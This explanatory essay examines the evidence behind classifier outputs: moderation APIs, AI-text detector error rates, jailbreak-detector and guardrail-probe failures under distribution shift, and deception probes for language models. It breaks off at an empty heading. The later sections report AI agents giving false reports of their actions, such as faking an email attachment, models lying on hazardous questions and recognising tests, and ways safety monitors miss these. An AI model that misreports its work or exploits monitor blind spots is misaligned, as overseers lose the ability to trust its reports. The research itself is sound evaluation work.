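# What evidence justifies a binary classifier's yes or no output

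## What a classifier's yes or no claims

A binary classifier takes a case and returns one of two labels, yes or no. Examples include spam filters, programs that compare a traveller's face with a passport photo, detectors that schools use to check whether an AI wrote an essay, and filters that AI companies use to catch dangerous requests before they reach a model. Some classifiers consist of one hand-written rule, and others are large neural networks. Somebody then acts on the label, for example by binning an email, stopping a traveller or failing a student.

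Much of what justifies acting on a classifier's yes or no is statistical and concerns how often the classifier is wrong. Computer science, the philosophy of knowledge and the law have worked on other parts of the question. But an error rate is meaningless until someone has settled what counts as an error, which depends on what a yes is supposed to mean.

### From a film frame to a flag

OpenAI gives developers a free classifier for harmful text and images. OpenAI's guide to it, *Moderation*, shows the full result for one frame from a war film. The classifier first computes a score between 0 and 1 for each of thirteen categories. The frame scores 0.86 for violence, 0.38 for graphic violence and close to zero for everything else. Each score then becomes a label, which is true for violence and false for graphic violence. Classifiers usually turn scores into labels with a threshold, the score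 at or above which the label is yes. Finally, the classifier gives an overall label, "flagged", which is true here. In this report, a flag is a yes output considered before anyone has decided what to do about it.

The result does not include the thresholds. If the labels come from simple cutoffs, the film frame shows only that the cutoff for violence is no higher than 0.86 and the cutoff for graphic violence is above 0.38. In a forum thread, *Understanding category_scores moderation values*, a developer asks whether a score of 50% for sexual content means pornography or a woman in a short skirt. The thread also includes a request that OpenAI publish the cutoff alongside the label.

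A classifier's scores can put cases in a sensible order, with worse ones higher, even if the size of each score has no particular meaning. A score of 0.86 therefore may not mean an 86% chance that the image is violent. Earlier OpenAI documentation, which a user quotes in *Category Scores from Moderation OpenAI API*, warned developers not to treat the scores as probabilities. The current guide describes them as the model's confidence, which leaves unclear whether they can be read as probabilities.

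### Counting the right and wrong answers

A yes can be right or wrong and so can a no, which makes four possible results. Suppose a filter sees 1,000 messages, of which 50 really do ask for something dangerous. (The counts are invented.)

| | Truly yes | Truly no | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labelled yes | 45 (right yes) | 19 (wrong yes) | 64 |
| Labelled no | 5 (wrong no) | 931 (right no) | 936 |
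| Total | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |

The base rate is the share of all cases that are true yes cases, here 50 in 1,000, or 5%. The detection rate, also called sensitivity or recall, is the share of true yes cases that the classifier labels yes, here 45 in 50, or 90%. The false positive rate is the share of true no cases that it labels yes, here 19 in 950, or 2%. The flag rate is the share of all cases that it labels yes, here 64 in 1,000, or 6.4%. Precision is the share of yes outputs that are right, here 45 in 64, or about 70%.

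The same 19 mistakes are 2% of the harmless messages and 30% of the flags. Vendors tend to quote the more reassuring first figure, but someone judging whether a flag is correct needs the second.

Real evaluations seldom provide counts for the whole table. *Refusal Is Not Scored* (2026) reports an audit of a rule that detects a language model's refusals by searching for stock phrases and very short answers. The rule flagged 67 responses in one dataset, and a check by hand found that 63 were refusals and 4 were not, a precision of 0.94 (uncertainty range 0.85 to 0.98). These counts fill the top row, but the detection rate and the false positive rate remain unknown because both also need counts from the responses the rule did not flag.

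The average precision of 0.94 is misleading for some models. All 63 real refusals came from Llama 3.1. Gemma 3 and Mistral had one flagged response each, and both flags were wrong.

### Three things that share one word

In all four mistakes in that audit, the stock phrase appeared in the middle of a long, substantive answer to a prompt about North Korea. The rule correctly detected the phrase, but people wrongly took the flag to mean that the model had refused to answer.

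A classifier's output is one bit. The claim is the sentence that the bit stands for, and only the claim can be true or false of the world. The verdict is the output treated as settling what will be done about the case. Everyday phrases like "the system found a violation" don't distinguish between the three.

The output for the film frame is "true". By OpenAI's definition of the category, this means that the image "depicts death, violence, or physical injury", which is probably correct. It doesn't mean that anyone did something wrong. OpenAI adds that even a polite refusal can be flagged if it discusses the harmful thing it is refusing, and tells developers to use the scores as signals for their own policy, not as an automatic decision to block. Developers can still block automatically, and they choose both the threshold and what happens when a score exceeds it. For example, a sample configuration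 in NVIDIA's *OpenAI Moderations API*, part of the documentation for NVIDIA's own filtering software, makes a chatbot stop and decline whenever the violence score exceeds 0.5.

Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, likewise separates a classifier's label from the action taken on it. According to its *Refusals and fallback*, a flagged request may go to a less capable model or get no answer, depending on the model and the category. In *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5*, Anthropic says that requests flagged for cybersecurity fall back to an older model, while attempts to extract the model's internal reasoning are blocked outright. According to the same page, the classifiers examine everything the model reads, including web search results and files, so text that the user never typed can trigger a flag. A flag is therefore a claim about the exchange and does not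 by itself establish anything about the user.

People also make the opposite mistake, inferring a claim from an act. *BioFirewall* (2026), a paper on screening the genetic designs that AI agents produce, gave Claude models a mix of toxin sequences and harmless ones. Claude Sonnet 5 refused to engage with 83% of the toxins, but also with 38% of the harmless sequences. Claude Opus 4.8 refused 76% of the toxins and 7% of the harmless sequences. The measured detection rate changes by a factor of about ten depending on whether a refusal counts as a finding of danger. The paper's position is that a refusal is a policy response that correlates with hazard, and that counting it as a detection doesn't establish that the model screened the sequence at all. I think the most telling case is Claude Haiku 4.5, which refused only one sequence, a harmless one, giving invalid letter codes as the reason.

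### Boolean blindness

A Boolean is a value that can only be true or false. *Boolean Blindness*, a 2011 blog post by the computer scientist Robert Harper, argues that programmers use Booleans far too readily. The term comes from his colleague Dan Licata. A Boolean carries only its value, so anyone who wants to use it must know where it came from.

Harper's main example is the equality test. A program evaluates "e = e′" and gets back true or false. The expression looks like the statement that e and e′ are equal, but it is a piece of data that a function has computed. On Harper's account, a statement is true when it has a proof and false when it has a refutation. Someone has to establish separately that the function returns true when the two things are equal and false when they aren't, and the bit it returns doesn't record this. In some cases no such function can exist. A mathematician may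 prove that two particular functions on the integers are equal, but no program can decide equality for every pair of them.

The practical harm comes a few lines later, when the program holds several bits and the programmer has to remember what each one was about. Harper illustrates this with addition on whole numbers. To add x to y, a program can test whether x is zero. If it is, the answer is y. Otherwise, the program takes the number before x, adds y to it, and adds one. But the step that finds the number before x has no access to the earlier test, so it typically has to check again that x isn't zero. Harper's solution is to check how x was built. Either x is zero, or x is one more than some number x′, and in the second case the same check gives the program x′.

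The equality test can be fixed in a similar way. In Haskell, a programming language with a strict type system, the *Data.Type.Equality* module has a test for whether two types are the same. It returns either nothing or a special value. When a program inspects that value, the compiler obtains a proof that the types are equal and lets later code rely on it. But a "nothing" result includes no proof that the types differ, so it provides no more evidence than a plain false.

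Weaker versions are more common. *Overcoming Boolean blindness with Evidence* (2016) replaces a function that returns whether a number is prime with one that returns the number, wrapped in a type reserved for primes. This ties the answer to the number it concerns. The wrapper does not prove that the number is prime, and according to the post, trust in it comes from testing the function that creates it.

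A programmer can tell what a function's "true" means from its name and documentation, as long as the Boolean stays close to the function. *Boolean blindness* (2025) accepts Booleans that never leave the function that made them, and allows that a programmer may want to discard information for speed or privacy. For Booleans that would be used elsewhere, it recommends passing on the evidence instead. If the check was only whether x exceeds 5, that means passing on x.

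A classifier's flag often reaches someone who has never seen the documentation. OpenAI also passes on the score, which helps, but someone who receives a score of 0.86 still has to ask what it measures. Even the source of a refusal can be unclear. Anthropic notes in a billing guide for its Fable 5 model that a block by a classifier and a refusal by the model both reach the developer as "refusal", and only an additional field distinguishes them.

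### Writing the claim out in full

The first step in judging an output is to write down the sentence it stands for. Sometimes the classifier's owner has already done so. A sample policy from UC San Diego reads: "A request violates this policy if it asks for credentials or secret keys." A yes under this policy comes back with the category "secrets", and it is wrong if the request does not ask for either. The model in this example classifies by whatever policy the developer supplies, as OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) explains. If the policy changes, the same model's yes to the same message stands for a different claim.

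The meaning of "unsafe" is much harder to spell out. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) describes a classifier that gives the same yes to several kinds of request. Some are plainly harmful. Some are dual-use, meaning that the same knowledge serves good and bad ends. For example, the blood-pressure drug captopril came out of work on the toxic components of snake venom. Others are very likely benign, but Anthropic blocks them as a safety margin because they are close to the forbidden area. Specialists may also disagree about the borders. OpenAI concedes in its safety report on GPT-5 that its policy can conflict with expert assessments of dual-use technologies because the experts have no full consensus.

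A category's boundaries also change. Anthropic launched Fable 5 with almost all biology blocked, then retrained the classifier. In its own tests, the update of August 7, 2026 cut biology-related fallbacks by about 85%. According to the billing guide, the "bio" category fires on a topic, biology and life-sciences content. In Anthropic's later documentation, the category means that the request could enable biological harm, though beneficial work can trigger it too.

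A usable statement of what a flag means should therefore specify the category, the time and the margin of probably harmless requests included in the category. For example, a flag on August 10 might mean that, under the rules in force that day, the request or something the model read with it fell within the biology that Anthropic keeps from Fable 5, which includes some requests that are very likely harmless. Evidence for that claim may give almost no support to the claim that the user wanted help with a weapon.

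The choice of sentence also changes the counts. Suppose that 12 of the 19 wrong flags in the table were dual-use requests. Changing the claim from "harmful" to "harmful or dual-use" would make those 12 flags correct and raise precision from 45 in 64 (70%) to 57 in 64 (89%), with the same classifier outputs. The detection rate would have to be recounted, since the 931 requests that passed may include more dual-use ones.

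### What can stand behind a yes

The most common support for a classifier's claim is a track record, meaning counts of how often the classifier was right on earlier cases. OpenAI's *Omni-moderation-2024-09-26 Information for developers* (2026) publishes one for its moderation model. It gives each category a figure that summarises how well the scores balance precision and detection rate over all possible thresholds, with 1 as the best possible. Sexual content gets 0.950, violence 0.875 and threatening harassment only 0.637. The tests date from September 2024. The figures are for text only, so they don't directly support the flag on the film frame, which was an image.

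A witness is an object delivered with an output that lets someone else check that this particular output is right, unlike a track record, which is about other cases. If a program reports that 91 is not prime and supplies the factors 7 and 13, the recipient can multiply them and need not rely on the program's past performance. Computer scientists call a program that always supplies a witness a certifying algorithm. A filter for the "secrets" policy could come close by quoting the words that ask for the key. It is much harder to think of a witness for "could enable biological harm".

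Many classifiers instead give stated reasons, which vary widely in value. In Anthropic's documentation, the sample explanation given to the developer is that the request "could enable cyber harm", which restates the category in more words. The safeguard model in UC San Diego's example can return the reasoning behind its label, although the page instructs developers not to show it to users. Even a detailed reason needs testing, because a model can give a plausible reason that had no effect on the label.

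Independent evidence comes from a source other than the classifier and isn't prone to the same errors. *Refusal Is Not Scored* reports a hand check that provided such evidence. Each answer was judged by its content, without knowledge of which model wrote it or which phrase triggered the rule, and the judgment disagreed with the flag in four of 67 cases.

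## Measuring how often the classifier is wrong

To build a track record, a tester runs the classifier on labelled cases, whose right answers are already known, and counts the mistakes. The tester uses these counts to estimate the false positive rate and the detection rate.

AI-text detectors are a convenient example because their test labels are unusually reliable. OpenAI released ChatGPT on November 30, 2022, so testers can collect prose that people published before that date and count every flag on it as a false positive. They use language models to generate the AI-written passages.

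The tester directly learns how the detector did on the test passages, but a teacher with a flagged essay needs to know how the detector does on similar essays. The test helps with that if it included enough cases, the cases were independent and resembled the essay, and the tester used the same version and threshold as the school.

### Epoch AI's test of three detectors

In 2026 Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, tested three commercial detectors: Pangram, GPTZero and Originality.ai. Its human corpus had 495 passages of roughly 500 words, five from each of 99 well-known writers with a substantial body of work from before 2022. The passages were split evenly across blogging, fiction and scientific writing.

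Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote the AI passages. For each of 99 authors, each model read five real passages and wrote a new piece in the same style, on a subject it chose. Epoch then reduced that piece to a basic prompt, such as "Write a short story about a lost dog", and the model wrote another passage from the prompt without any sample of the author's style. This made 297 passages of each kind.

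Epoch used each detector's output at its default setting. Pangram and GPTZero sometimes return "Mixed", meaning part human and part AI. Epoch counted every "Mixed" result as an error because none of the passages was mixed.

| Detector | Human passages flagged (of 495) | Plainly prompted AI passages missed (of 297) | Style-imitating AI passages missed (of 297) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pangram | 0 | 0 | 30 (10%) |
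| GPTZero | 0 | 2 | 32 (11%) |
| Originality.ai | 19 (4%) | 1 | 53 (18%) |

Sixteen of Originality.ai's 19 false positives were on fiction. Its false positive rate was about 10% on fiction and 1% on everything else, so the 4% average is a poor estimate for either.

The missed imitations cluster too, mostly in scientific writing, where each detector missed between 24% and 29%. Pangram did worst on scientific passages by Gemini, missing 16 of 33, but with so few passages, the 95% interval for that rate runs from about a third to about two thirds. If "Mixed" counts as catching the AI, Pangram's overall miss rate on imitations drops from 10.1% to 6.1%.

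### How much zero errors can show

Pangram and GPTZero made no mistakes on 495 human passages, but their false positive rates could still be above zero. If a detector wrongly flags a share p of all human passages, and the test passages are independent, its chance of making no errors on n passages is (1 − p)ⁿ. For 495 passages, that chance is only 0.7% if p is 1%, so a rate that high is hard to believe. If p is 0.2%, the chance is 37%, so the test can't rule out that rate.

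When a classifier makes no errors on n cases, the usual convention is to exclude any error rate that would produce that result less than 5% of the time. The highest remaining rate is 1 − 0.05^(1/n), which is 0.6% for 495 passages. Dividing 3 by n gives a good approximation. For Originality.ai, which made 19 errors, the same reasoning gives a range of roughly 2.5% to 5.9% for the error rate.

The 0.6% upper limit assumes that the passages are independent, but Epoch warns that its human passages are not fully so. Five passages by one author share that author's habits, so a detector that misclassifies one may well misclassify the others. If each author's five passages always passed or failed together, the test would have only 99 independent cases and the upper limit would rise to 3%. A school system that checks 10,000 human-written essays a year would get 60 false flags at a rate of 0.6% and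 300 at 3%.

The truth probably lies between the two. A standard correction divides the number of passages by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of passages per author and ρ is the correlation between errors on passages by the same author. If ρ were 0.25, the 495 passages would count as about 248 independent ones, and the limit would be 1.2%. But ρ can't be estimated from a test with no errors, because there are no errors to correlate. Originality.ai did make errors, so its ρ could be estimated, but Epoch's published tables don't show whether its 16 flags on fiction came from 16 authors or from as few as four.

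Epoch considers the miss rates unaffected because each AI passage was generated separately. That may be slightly optimistic. Three models imitated each author from the same five passages, and if imitating an author's style makes one model's text harder to detect, it may do the same for all three.

Showing with 95% confidence that a false positive rate is below 0.5% takes 598 independent cases with no errors, or about 950 with one error. A small test with no errors is therefore weak evidence of a low rate. HEPI's *AI detectors and the fairness gap*, an essay from a British higher education think tank, cites a study in which the detector flagged none of 160 genuine student assignments. Even if all 160 were independent, the true rate could be as high as 1.9% at the same confidence level.

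Precision has the same problem when a classifier has produced very few flags. Flater (2019) explains in *Unreliable evidence in binary classification problems* that both main schools of statistics estimate a test's predictive value poorly when the sample contains very few or very many positive results. In the refusal audit described earlier, the rule flagged one answer from Gemma 3, and that flag was wrong. Its measured precision on that model is zero, but one wrong flag is compatible with a true precision of up to 95%. Flater found no neat way to account for this uncertainty without worsening the results for better-measured cases.

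### A bigger test, with tuned thresholds

Jabarian and Imas (2025), in *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection*, used a larger and more varied corpus. They collected 1,992 human passages from before 2020 in six genres, and had GPT-4.1, Claude Opus 4, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.0 Flash each write a matching set. They tested the same three commercial detectors, in earlier versions, plus RoBERTa, an open-source detector trained on the output of the much older GPT-2. These were the false positive rates:

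| Genre | Human passages | Average words | Pangram | Originality.ai | GPTZero | RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novels | 1,000 | 967 | 0% | 0.25% | 0.45% | 53% |
| Résumés | 192 | 790 | 0% | 0.13% | 0% | 69% |
| News | 300 | 460 | 0.08% | 0.26% | 1.0% | 78% |
| Blogs | 200 | 199 | 0% | 0% | 0.5% | 65% |
| Restaurant reviews | 100 | 133 | 0.75% | 2.2% | 1.0% | 52% |
| Amazon reviews | 200 | 80 | 0.5% | 1.7% | 2.4% | 31% |

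The commercial detectors did worst on the shortest texts. They missed few AI passages even in the worst combination of genre and AI model, where Pangram missed 2%, Originality.ai 4.5% and GPTZero 7%, compared with 51% for RoBERTa.

Some of these percentages look more precise than their sample sizes allow. A rate of 0.08% on 300 news passages would be a quarter of a passage, so it is presumably an average over four comparisons, one per AI model, that reuse the same human texts. The reused texts don't count as independent cases. In a separate test on snippets under 50 words, Pangram missed 22% of the news items that Claude Opus 4 wrote. The percentages in that table are consistent with a sample of nine, so 22% probably means two missed snippets.

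The bigger issue is that Jabarian and Imas chose the thresholds using the same texts on which they then reported detection and false positive rates. For each detector and genre, they picked the threshold that gave the largest gap between the two rates, which they acknowledge lets each detector perform at its best. Pangram's threshold was 0.002 for restaurant reviews and 1.0 for novels. A school has no labelled texts of its own for setting thresholds this way, so its results will usually be worse.

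The paper also gives rates for a fixed threshold of 0.5 across all genres. At that threshold, Pangram flagged none of the 1,992 human passages, Originality.ai flagged 0.1%, GPTZero 0.7% and RoBERTa 95%. Pangram missed 1% to 3% of the AI text, depending on which model wrote it. Originality.ai missed 37% of the text by Claude Opus 4, although it had missed at most 4.5% with tuned thresholds. Both figures are accurate, but a buyer who sees only the 4.5% will greatly overestimate how much AI text the detector catches at 0.5.

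Pangram flagged none of the 1,992 human-written passages, which is strong evidence by the standard of the last section. If the passages were independent, the upper limit on its false positive rate would be 0.15%. But half of them are excerpts from novels published before 2000, and none are student essays. False positive rates don't carry over reliably even between kinds of fiction. Originality.ai flagged a quarter of a percent of these novel excerpts and about 10% of Epoch's short fiction. The two tests used different detector versions, thresholds and texts, so we can't tell which of these caused the difference.

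Detection rates may apply even less well to new settings, because people who want to avoid detection change their methods. Jabarian and Imas also ran the AI passages through StealthGPT, a "humanizer" that rewrites AI text to look human. Pangram still missed at most 5% of them in any genre, while GPTZero missed about half or more in most genres. A year later, *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* (2026) reported that more than 96% of humanized rewrites got past both detectors.

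### Writers who learned English later

In a 2023 study, Stanford researchers ran seven AI detectors on 91 essays that non-native speakers had written for the TOEFL, a test of English. On average, the detectors flagged 61% of the essays as AI-generated, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Detectors Biased Against Non-Native English Writers*. Eighteen essays were flagged by all seven detectors, and 89 were flagged by at least one. The same detectors were nearly perfect on essays by American eighth-graders.

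The likely cause was perplexity, a measure of how poorly a language model predicts each next word. AI text tends to have low perplexity, and so does prose with a limited vocabulary. The study, which also appears in *Computational Approaches to Understanding Large Language Model Impact on Writing* (2025), tested this by having ChatGPT enrich the vocabulary of the TOEFL essays, and false positives fell sharply. Simplifying the vocabulary of the American essays increased false positives.

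That finding is good evidence about seven detectors from early 2023, but weak evidence about the detectors that schools buy now, some of which don't use perplexity. The makers have tested their products on the same essays. Pangram says that it flags none of them, and that GPTZero reports a rate of 1.1% plus another 6.6% marked as possible AI content. These are vendors' figures on a small public dataset that any maker could have used to tune its detector. Even if the figures are accurate, no errors in 91 essays is consistent with a true error rate of 3.2%.

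The best newer evidence comes from real applications to an American master's programme in public policy. In *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized*, Isley, Gaebler and Goel (2026) ran GPTZero and Pangram on essays from three admissions cycles before ChatGPT could have been used. GPTZero flagged at least one essay from 0.8% of applicants, and Pangram from 0.3%. Since each applicant submitted at least five essays, the rates per essay were lower. They found no evidence of a higher false positive rate among international applicants or among those who had taken an English test.

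This rules out a rate near 61% for these detectors and these applicants, but it can't rule out a modest gap. Only 1,580 applicants reported English test scores over all six years of the data, and the three early years contain only part of that group. At a rate of 0.8%, even the whole group would produce only about 13 false flags. People who apply to a selective graduate programme may also write better English than the average TOEFL candidate.

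The low rates also depend on what counts as a yes and how the text is prepared. For GPTZero, Isley and colleagues counted only high-confidence "AI" verdicts. When they also accepted "mixed" verdicts and lower confidence, the false positive rate per essay rose about tenfold. Before running the detectors, they stripped out headers, essay questions and leftover formatting, which changed the label on 1,015 essays across the six years, 865 of them from AI to not AI. A school that uploads the whole file, with the question at the top, may therefore get flags that the published rates don't cover.

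Park, Jeong and Kim (2026), in *Style as a Confound*, studied a much larger set of non-native writing, from a company that edits academic English. On more than 100,000 manuscripts from before ChatGPT, the false positive rates of 13 publicly available detectors ranged from 0% to 100%. The researchers rescaled all the scores to between 0 and 1 and used a threshold of 0.5 for every detector, so a detector that flags everything may just have the wrong threshold. The effect of editing is more informative, because the author and the content stayed the same while the wording changed. After a human editor had polished the English, one detector's false positive rate rose from 25% to 32% and another's fell from 17% to 8%, so these detectors were responding to wording. But the study included no native writers and no commercial detectors, so it can't show whether current products treat native and non-native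 writers differently.

Small differences between groups are hard to detect. In *The misclassification of autistic writing as AI-generated*, Chambers and Kelley (2026) compared posts from Reddit forums for autistic people with posts from general forums. They kept one post per user, which avoids the problem with Epoch's five passages per author. OpenAI's old GPT-2 detector flagged 1.9% of the autism forum posts and 1.5% of the general forum posts. When they cut all posts to 300 words, the rates were 1.7% and 1.2%. The detector is obsolete and forum membership is a rough guide to who is autistic, but the study shows that it can take about 60,000 posts to establish a difference of less than half a percentage point.

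Epoch's test doesn't establish the false positive rate for non-native writers either. Epoch chose established authors with years of published work and reported results by genre and by AI model, but not by first language. The runs with no false positives put an upper bound on the rate only for writers like those 99. The rate could differ for a second-year student writing in a third language, and testing more passages by well-known bloggers wouldn't measure it.

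For many such students, the greater risk today may come from AI help that their school allows. According to *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity*, Pangram flagged 64% to 80% of published abstracts that had received only light AI edits, and GPTZero flagged 38% to 49%. These flags are errors if a yes means that AI wrote the text, but not if it means only that AI was used on it.

### When the cases or the classifier change

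Even a good test can go out of date as new users arrive or attackers invent new tricks. A test set may also have never resembled real traffic. Statisticians call this mismatch between the cases in the test and the cases in use distribution shift.

In *Beyond AUROC*, Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues (2026) measured that last problem in detectors of jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get a language model past its safety training. They set each detector's threshold to flag 5% of harmless prompts from a curated collection, then ran the detector on harmless prompts from real users. One detector, MTK, flagged between 11.6% and 27.2% of those, depending on which of four language models it was monitoring.

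They had used only 200 prompts to set the threshold, so they could expect some deviation, but chance alone would seldom raise the false positive rate above about 9%. When they set MTK's threshold with equally small samples of real users' prompts, the rate stayed lower. The excess was therefore due to the kind of prompt used, and adding more prompts of that kind would not have helped. However, correcting the threshold also reduced MTK's average detection rate on Llama 3 across twelve types of jailbreak, from 93% to 74%.

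A classifier can also go wrong when the prompts stay the same. Some safety filters are probes, small classifiers that read the internal activity of a language model. When the developer updates the model, the probe receives different numbers for the same prompt. In *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, Shire and Kim (2026) set thresholds for a 1% false positive rate, then swapped in updated models without changing the probes. In the worst case, the false positive rate rose from 1.01% to 15.12%. The rate at least doubled in 8 of 9 comparisons in the first round. In the second round, it at least doubled in 2 of 9 and fell by at least half in 1.

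AUROC, a common quality check, would have missed this. It is the chance that a randomly chosen harmful prompt scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one, so it depends only on the order of the scores. If an update raises every score by the same amount, AUROC stays the same even though many harmless prompts cross the threshold. In Shire and Kim's 18 comparisons, it never changed by more than 0.0058. To fix the problem, they only had to score a stored set of harmless prompts with the new model and reset the threshold. This brought the false positive rate back to its target in all nine comparisons of the first round.

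In *I Can't Believe It's Not Robust*, Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026) added artificial noise to the numbers that a toxicity classifier reads, and its AUROC fell from 85% to 50%, which is no better than guessing. The classifier's average confidence dropped by only 14%, and it made 72% of its mistakes with high confidence. But the paper cautions that real updates may not behave like this noise, and Shire and Kim's real updates barely changed the ranking. The noise may also be larger than it looks. By the paper's formula for random noise, a magnitude of 0.02 in each of 896 dimensions adds up to about 60% of the length of the original vector. The experiment still shows that monitoring a classifier's confidence is a poor way to detect that it is failing.

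Versions matter for commercial detectors too. Epoch recorded the versions it used in June 2026 because makers can update their detectors without notice. It used Pangram 3.3.2, while Isley and colleagues had used 3.1 and Jabarian and Imas had used a release from May 2025. A teacher who cites any of these studies to defend a flag should check which version produced the flag.

Operators can try to detect a shift as it happens. *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* (Leong, 2026) tested a monitor that needs no labels. It compares the most recent 100 or 200 scores with a reference set from the start, and raises an alarm when the two distributions differ too much. Leong fed it 500 harmless prompts followed by 300 from a different source, such as paraphrased harmful requests or known jailbreaks. In 86.8% of 800 runs with four classifiers, the monitor detected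 the change and raised no alarm on a parallel stream that had no shift. With the 100-score window, detection took about 40 prompts on average.

All of the old prompts were harmless and most of the new ones were harmful, so the scores changed a lot at a known moment. Real shifts are rarely so abrupt. Leong says explicitly that the figure measures detection of a constructed change in the scores, not of lost accuracy. On more varied harmless traffic, false alarms became 5.4 times as frequent unless Leong recalibrated the monitor.

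The hardest shift to notice is one where the cases look the same but the right answers change. For example, a school might start allowing AI grammar correction, so that essays that used to be violations no longer are. Neither the essays nor their scores would show the change. *Available Guardrails* (2026), a paper on classifiers with statistical guarantees, simulated small changes of this kind. Monitoring detected only 11.3% of them within 2,000 probes, and the classifier kept acting on traffic in the meantime. The paper's formal guarantees hold only for the distribution on which the classifier was certified.

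## Estimating errors when nobody knows the right answer

Testers of AI-text detectors can use publication dates to identify human writing, but no such record shows whether a language model is being deceptive, or whether someone who asks how to get into a neighbour's Wi-Fi means to do harm. In those cases, testers have to label something they can observe, such as the instructions the model received, and use it as a stand-in. The error rates they report then measure how often the classifier disagrees with the stand-in.

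### How a probe learns to detect deception

A language model represents each word or part of a word as a long list of numbers, called activations, which every layer of the network updates. A linear probe multiplies each number by a fixed weight and adds the results to get a score. Training the probe means finding weights that give deceptive examples high scores and honest ones low scores.

*One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (Natarajan, Jain and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual way to train a deception probe. Researchers tell the model to pretend to be either an honest or a deceptive person, then insert the same factual sentence, which the model didn't write, as its reply in both cases. They record the activations for all but the last few words, so that the probe can't learn whether the finished sentence is true. The probe then learns to tell which instruction the model received, so the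 training label is the instruction.

On ten other sets of honest and deceptive replies, this probe's average AUROC was 0.689, where 0.5 is guessing. On one set it was 0.374, so honest replies usually scored higher than deceptive ones. Across 2,000 probes, the wording of the two instructions explained 71% of the variation in performance. In nine of the ten sets, probes trained on part of the set scored at least 0.993 on the rest. Activations therefore contain something that separates honest from deceptive replies within a set, but much of it may be specific to that set.

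### What the labels rest on

Kumar (2026), in *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs*, found that models instructed to lie had still given the correct answer in 29% to 41% of the examples labelled deceptive. The probes did equally well on these examples and on real lies, with an AUROC of at least 0.998 on both in the two models compared.

 

The probes may therefore have detected the instruction, or an intention to follow it, rather than a lie. If a flag is supposed to indicate a lie, the flags on correct answers were false positives that the test counted as successes.

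Staged scenarios have a different weakness, which is that the model may treat them as fiction or recognize them as tests. In one example from MASK, a test of honesty, the prompt casts the model as a secret service agent with a security incident to hide, and the president asks whether the documents are safe. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro said they were, which MASK would label dishonest. But it also wrote stage directions about its own posture and steady voice, as if writing fiction. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, asked Gemini who would most likely write such prompts, and it very often answered that an AI safety researcher would.

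Smith and colleagues argue that researchers lack reliable examples of strategic deception, which they define as systematic attempts to cause a false belief in order to achieve something. To label a reply as strategic deception, a tester must know what the model believes and what it is trying to do, and the same behaviour often has a simpler explanation. A model trained to give wrong answers to anyone named Alice may be acting on reflex, like an opossum playing dead. A prompt can also change what the model believes. When they told Gemini that it was Qwen, a different company's model, they found it very hard to make Gemini stop claiming to be Qwen, so the claim may not have been a lie.

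One response is to detect lies and leave intent aside. In Liars' Bench, a collection of lies and honest replies from four models, a statement is a lie if it contradicts what the model consistently says when it has no reason to lie. *Beyond Liars' Bench* (Moustafa, Feser and Mai, 2026) describes a part of the collection in which a model under pressure picks a wrong answer to a hazardous question after showing elsewhere that it knows the right one. Smith and colleagues reply that the Liars' Bench definition still assumes that the model believes the same thing in both contexts. They also tried an earlier version of the hazardous-question test, in which the model was told that a correct answer would help to build a bioweapon and that it must reply with a single letter. Gemma 3 often gave a wrong letter but then explained that it had done so to disrupt the user's plan, so it was hardly trying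 to deceive the user.

Researchers also train models to hide something, so that they know what the lie is. But *Did you lie?* (2026) surveyed seven families of such models and found limited evidence that most of them hold the belief they are supposed to be hiding. Researchers can also label a response as deceptive if the model's written reasoning contains a plan to deceive. Smith and colleagues consider such labels sound for current models, although any deception that the model doesn't write down is labelled honest. They accept that detectors trained on staged examples may work on real deception, but argue that nobody can measure how well without real examples.

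A label is easier to defend when it makes a narrower claim. *AgentDecept* (Zhang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) compared AI agents' reports with records of what the agents had done. One agent had to forward an email with a return label attached, but the attachment was unreadable. The agent created its own file with the original name, sent that, and reported that it had sent the printable label. The record shows that the report was false. *AgentDecept*'s label covers misleading reports and explicitly leaves out intent.

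### Detection at a fixed false positive rate

Zhang and colleagues also trained a probe to detect reports that the record contradicts. Its AUROC was 0.979, but its detection rate depended heavily on the threshold:

| False positive rate per turn | Runs with false reports detected (of 37) |
|---|---|
| 1% | 7 (19%) |
| 2% | 21 (57%) |
| 5% | 37 (100%) |

The false positive rate is per turn and the detection rate is per run. Runs in the benchmark averaged 16 turns, so the share of honest runs with at least one false flag may be well above 1%. The probe used activations from GLM-4.7-Flash as that model processed transcripts written by Gemini. The probe could therefore detect signs of a false report in the text, but it had no access to Gemini's internal state.

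The lies in Liars' Bench are harder to catch. In *The Geometry of Lies*, Al Zami, Shanaz and colleagues (2026) tested a probe on cases where Llama 3.3 denies knowing the answer to a hazardous question, although it has shown that it knows. The probe mostly scored these lies higher than honest replies to the same kind of question, with an AUROC of 0.936, but it caught none of the 139 lies at a threshold that flags 1% of answers to ordinary instructions. When Al Zami and colleagues instead set thresholds to flag 1% of each test set's own honest answers, none of six detectors caught more than 47% of the lies on any of four models.

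Even the good AUROC may have little to do with lying, because 125 of the 139 lies were denials of knowledge, which were rare among the honest replies. Checking only whether a reply denies knowledge gives an AUROC of 0.916. One detector flagged 88% of the lies but also 95% of the honest denials, much as the refusal rule described earlier was triggered by stock phrases.

To remove this shortcut, Al Zami and colleagues compared only replies that read exactly "I do not know the answer", of which 78 were lies and 112 were true. On Llama, their three main detectors built from role-play did no better than random weights could by chance. A detector built by comparing questions the model can answer with questions nobody can answer did somewhat better, with an AUROC of 0.793. The same method worked on Mistral and, narrowly, on Qwen, but not on Gemma, which had only 34 lies to test.

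### When annotators disagree

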